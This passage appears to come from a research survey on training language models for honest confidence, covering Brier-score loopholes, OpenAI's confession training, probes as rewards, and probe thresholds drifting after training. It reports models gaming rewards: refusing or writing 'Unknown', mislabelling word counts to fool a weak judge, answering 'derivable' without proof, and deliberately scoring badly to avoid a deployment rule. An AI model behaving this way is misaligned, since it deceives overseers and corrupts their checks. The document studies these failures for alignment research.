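Training on the Brier score alone can reward a model for not trying to answer. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of at least 0.21, but if it writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it is certain to be wrong and the penalty is 0. Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer removes this incentive. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², where p is its chance of being right. Even a 30% chance gives an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0 for writing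 "Unknown". But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward at 30% is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and writing "Unknown" gives a higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do find this loophole. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on a set of questions much like the one in the previous experiment. Its accuracy was:

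| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost a larger share of its correct answers on harder questions, as the calculation predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty.

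Tan, Lin and colleagues also worked out which rewards do not create this incentive, and most of those they tested preserved accuracy. In the one clear exception, a reward that met all their conditions still lowered accuracy on the easier problems in that mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The conditions concern the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach.

The order of training also matters. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) first trained a model for accuracy, then for confidence alone. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the answers became refusals or trivial text, such as a request for more context with a stated confidence of 0.003. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for accuracy and training for calibration can push the weights in conflicting directions, and that separating the two objectives improved calibration while preserving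 reasoning performance.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a more detailed flag, a report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and this score determines the confession's reward but never affects the answer's. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting what it did.

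In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of instruction-breaking answers that went unreported must be higher. If half of all answers broke instructions, for example, the model would have failed to report 8.8% of those.

One experiment tested the worry about optimisation directly by using a weak judge to train both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks included writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by labelling its sentences with word counts. In one letter it wrote "(12)" after an 11-word sentence. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model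 admitted nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing expected rewards. If an honest attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission that points to the fault is easy to verify, and if the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

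The argument works for faults the model can point to, but a confession that lists no faults is much harder to verify because the judge has to check the whole answer. OpenAI found that almost all missed faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. For example, a model that has learned that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 would not report that date as an error.

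Training did not improve every kind of confession. Barak and colleagues report that confessions appeared to get worse in a test where models deliberately scored badly to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Like Damani and colleagues, they think using the same weights for the answer and the report on it may help, because the confession can draw on the hidden states behind the answer. They had not yet measured how much this helps.

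### Probes as rewards

Training can also use a probe as the judge. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* with a 12-billion-weight Gemma model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's long answers by searching the web, then trained probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's hidden states. When one of these probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning used those scores as its main reward. The scoring cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

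The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The improvement came from three sources:

- *Better first drafts.* The trained model made 10% fewer false claims even without the monitor.
- *Corrections in the text.* Inserting corrections as the model wrote made it more careful afterwards, which contributed 35 percentage points.
- *Repairs.* Correcting or retracting the flagged claims contributed the other 13 points.

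The original Gemma, with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 58% reduction also relied on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to pick the best. The monitor detected only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false.

Prasad and colleagues made the probe more like a fixed rule by having the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text during training. The trained model could change what it wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented a given text. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. After training, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own hidden states.

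A model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might produce this. Gemini supplied both the probe labels and the final grades, so the main result would not show whether the system had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, though the researchers also checked examples by hand.

### A fixed threshold after more training

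A model's reported confidence can change separately from its answer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes interventions inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that changed its reported confidence while largely preserving its accuracy. Ordinary training can also shift a signal in the hidden states, even if the reward is unrelated to that signal.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with a valid certificate. When an unproved "derivable" earned more than the expected reward for attempting a certificate, the model often shifted to answering "derivable" almost every time.

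Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe that separated derivable from underivable cases. In ten models that collapsed in this way, the same probe still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original threshold it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable. The scores had shifted while mostly keeping their order, so a high AUROC after training doesn't guarantee that the original threshold still works. In models that stayed honest, that threshold still classified at least 91% of cases correctly.

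Refitting the probe can solve this problem. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against probes that they kept refitting as the models changed. Honesty scores rose, and a new probe fitted at the end separated the two classes about as well as one fitted to the original model, which suggests that training against a probe need not destroy the signal. But each refit of a supervised probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to check again which of the model's answers are wrong.
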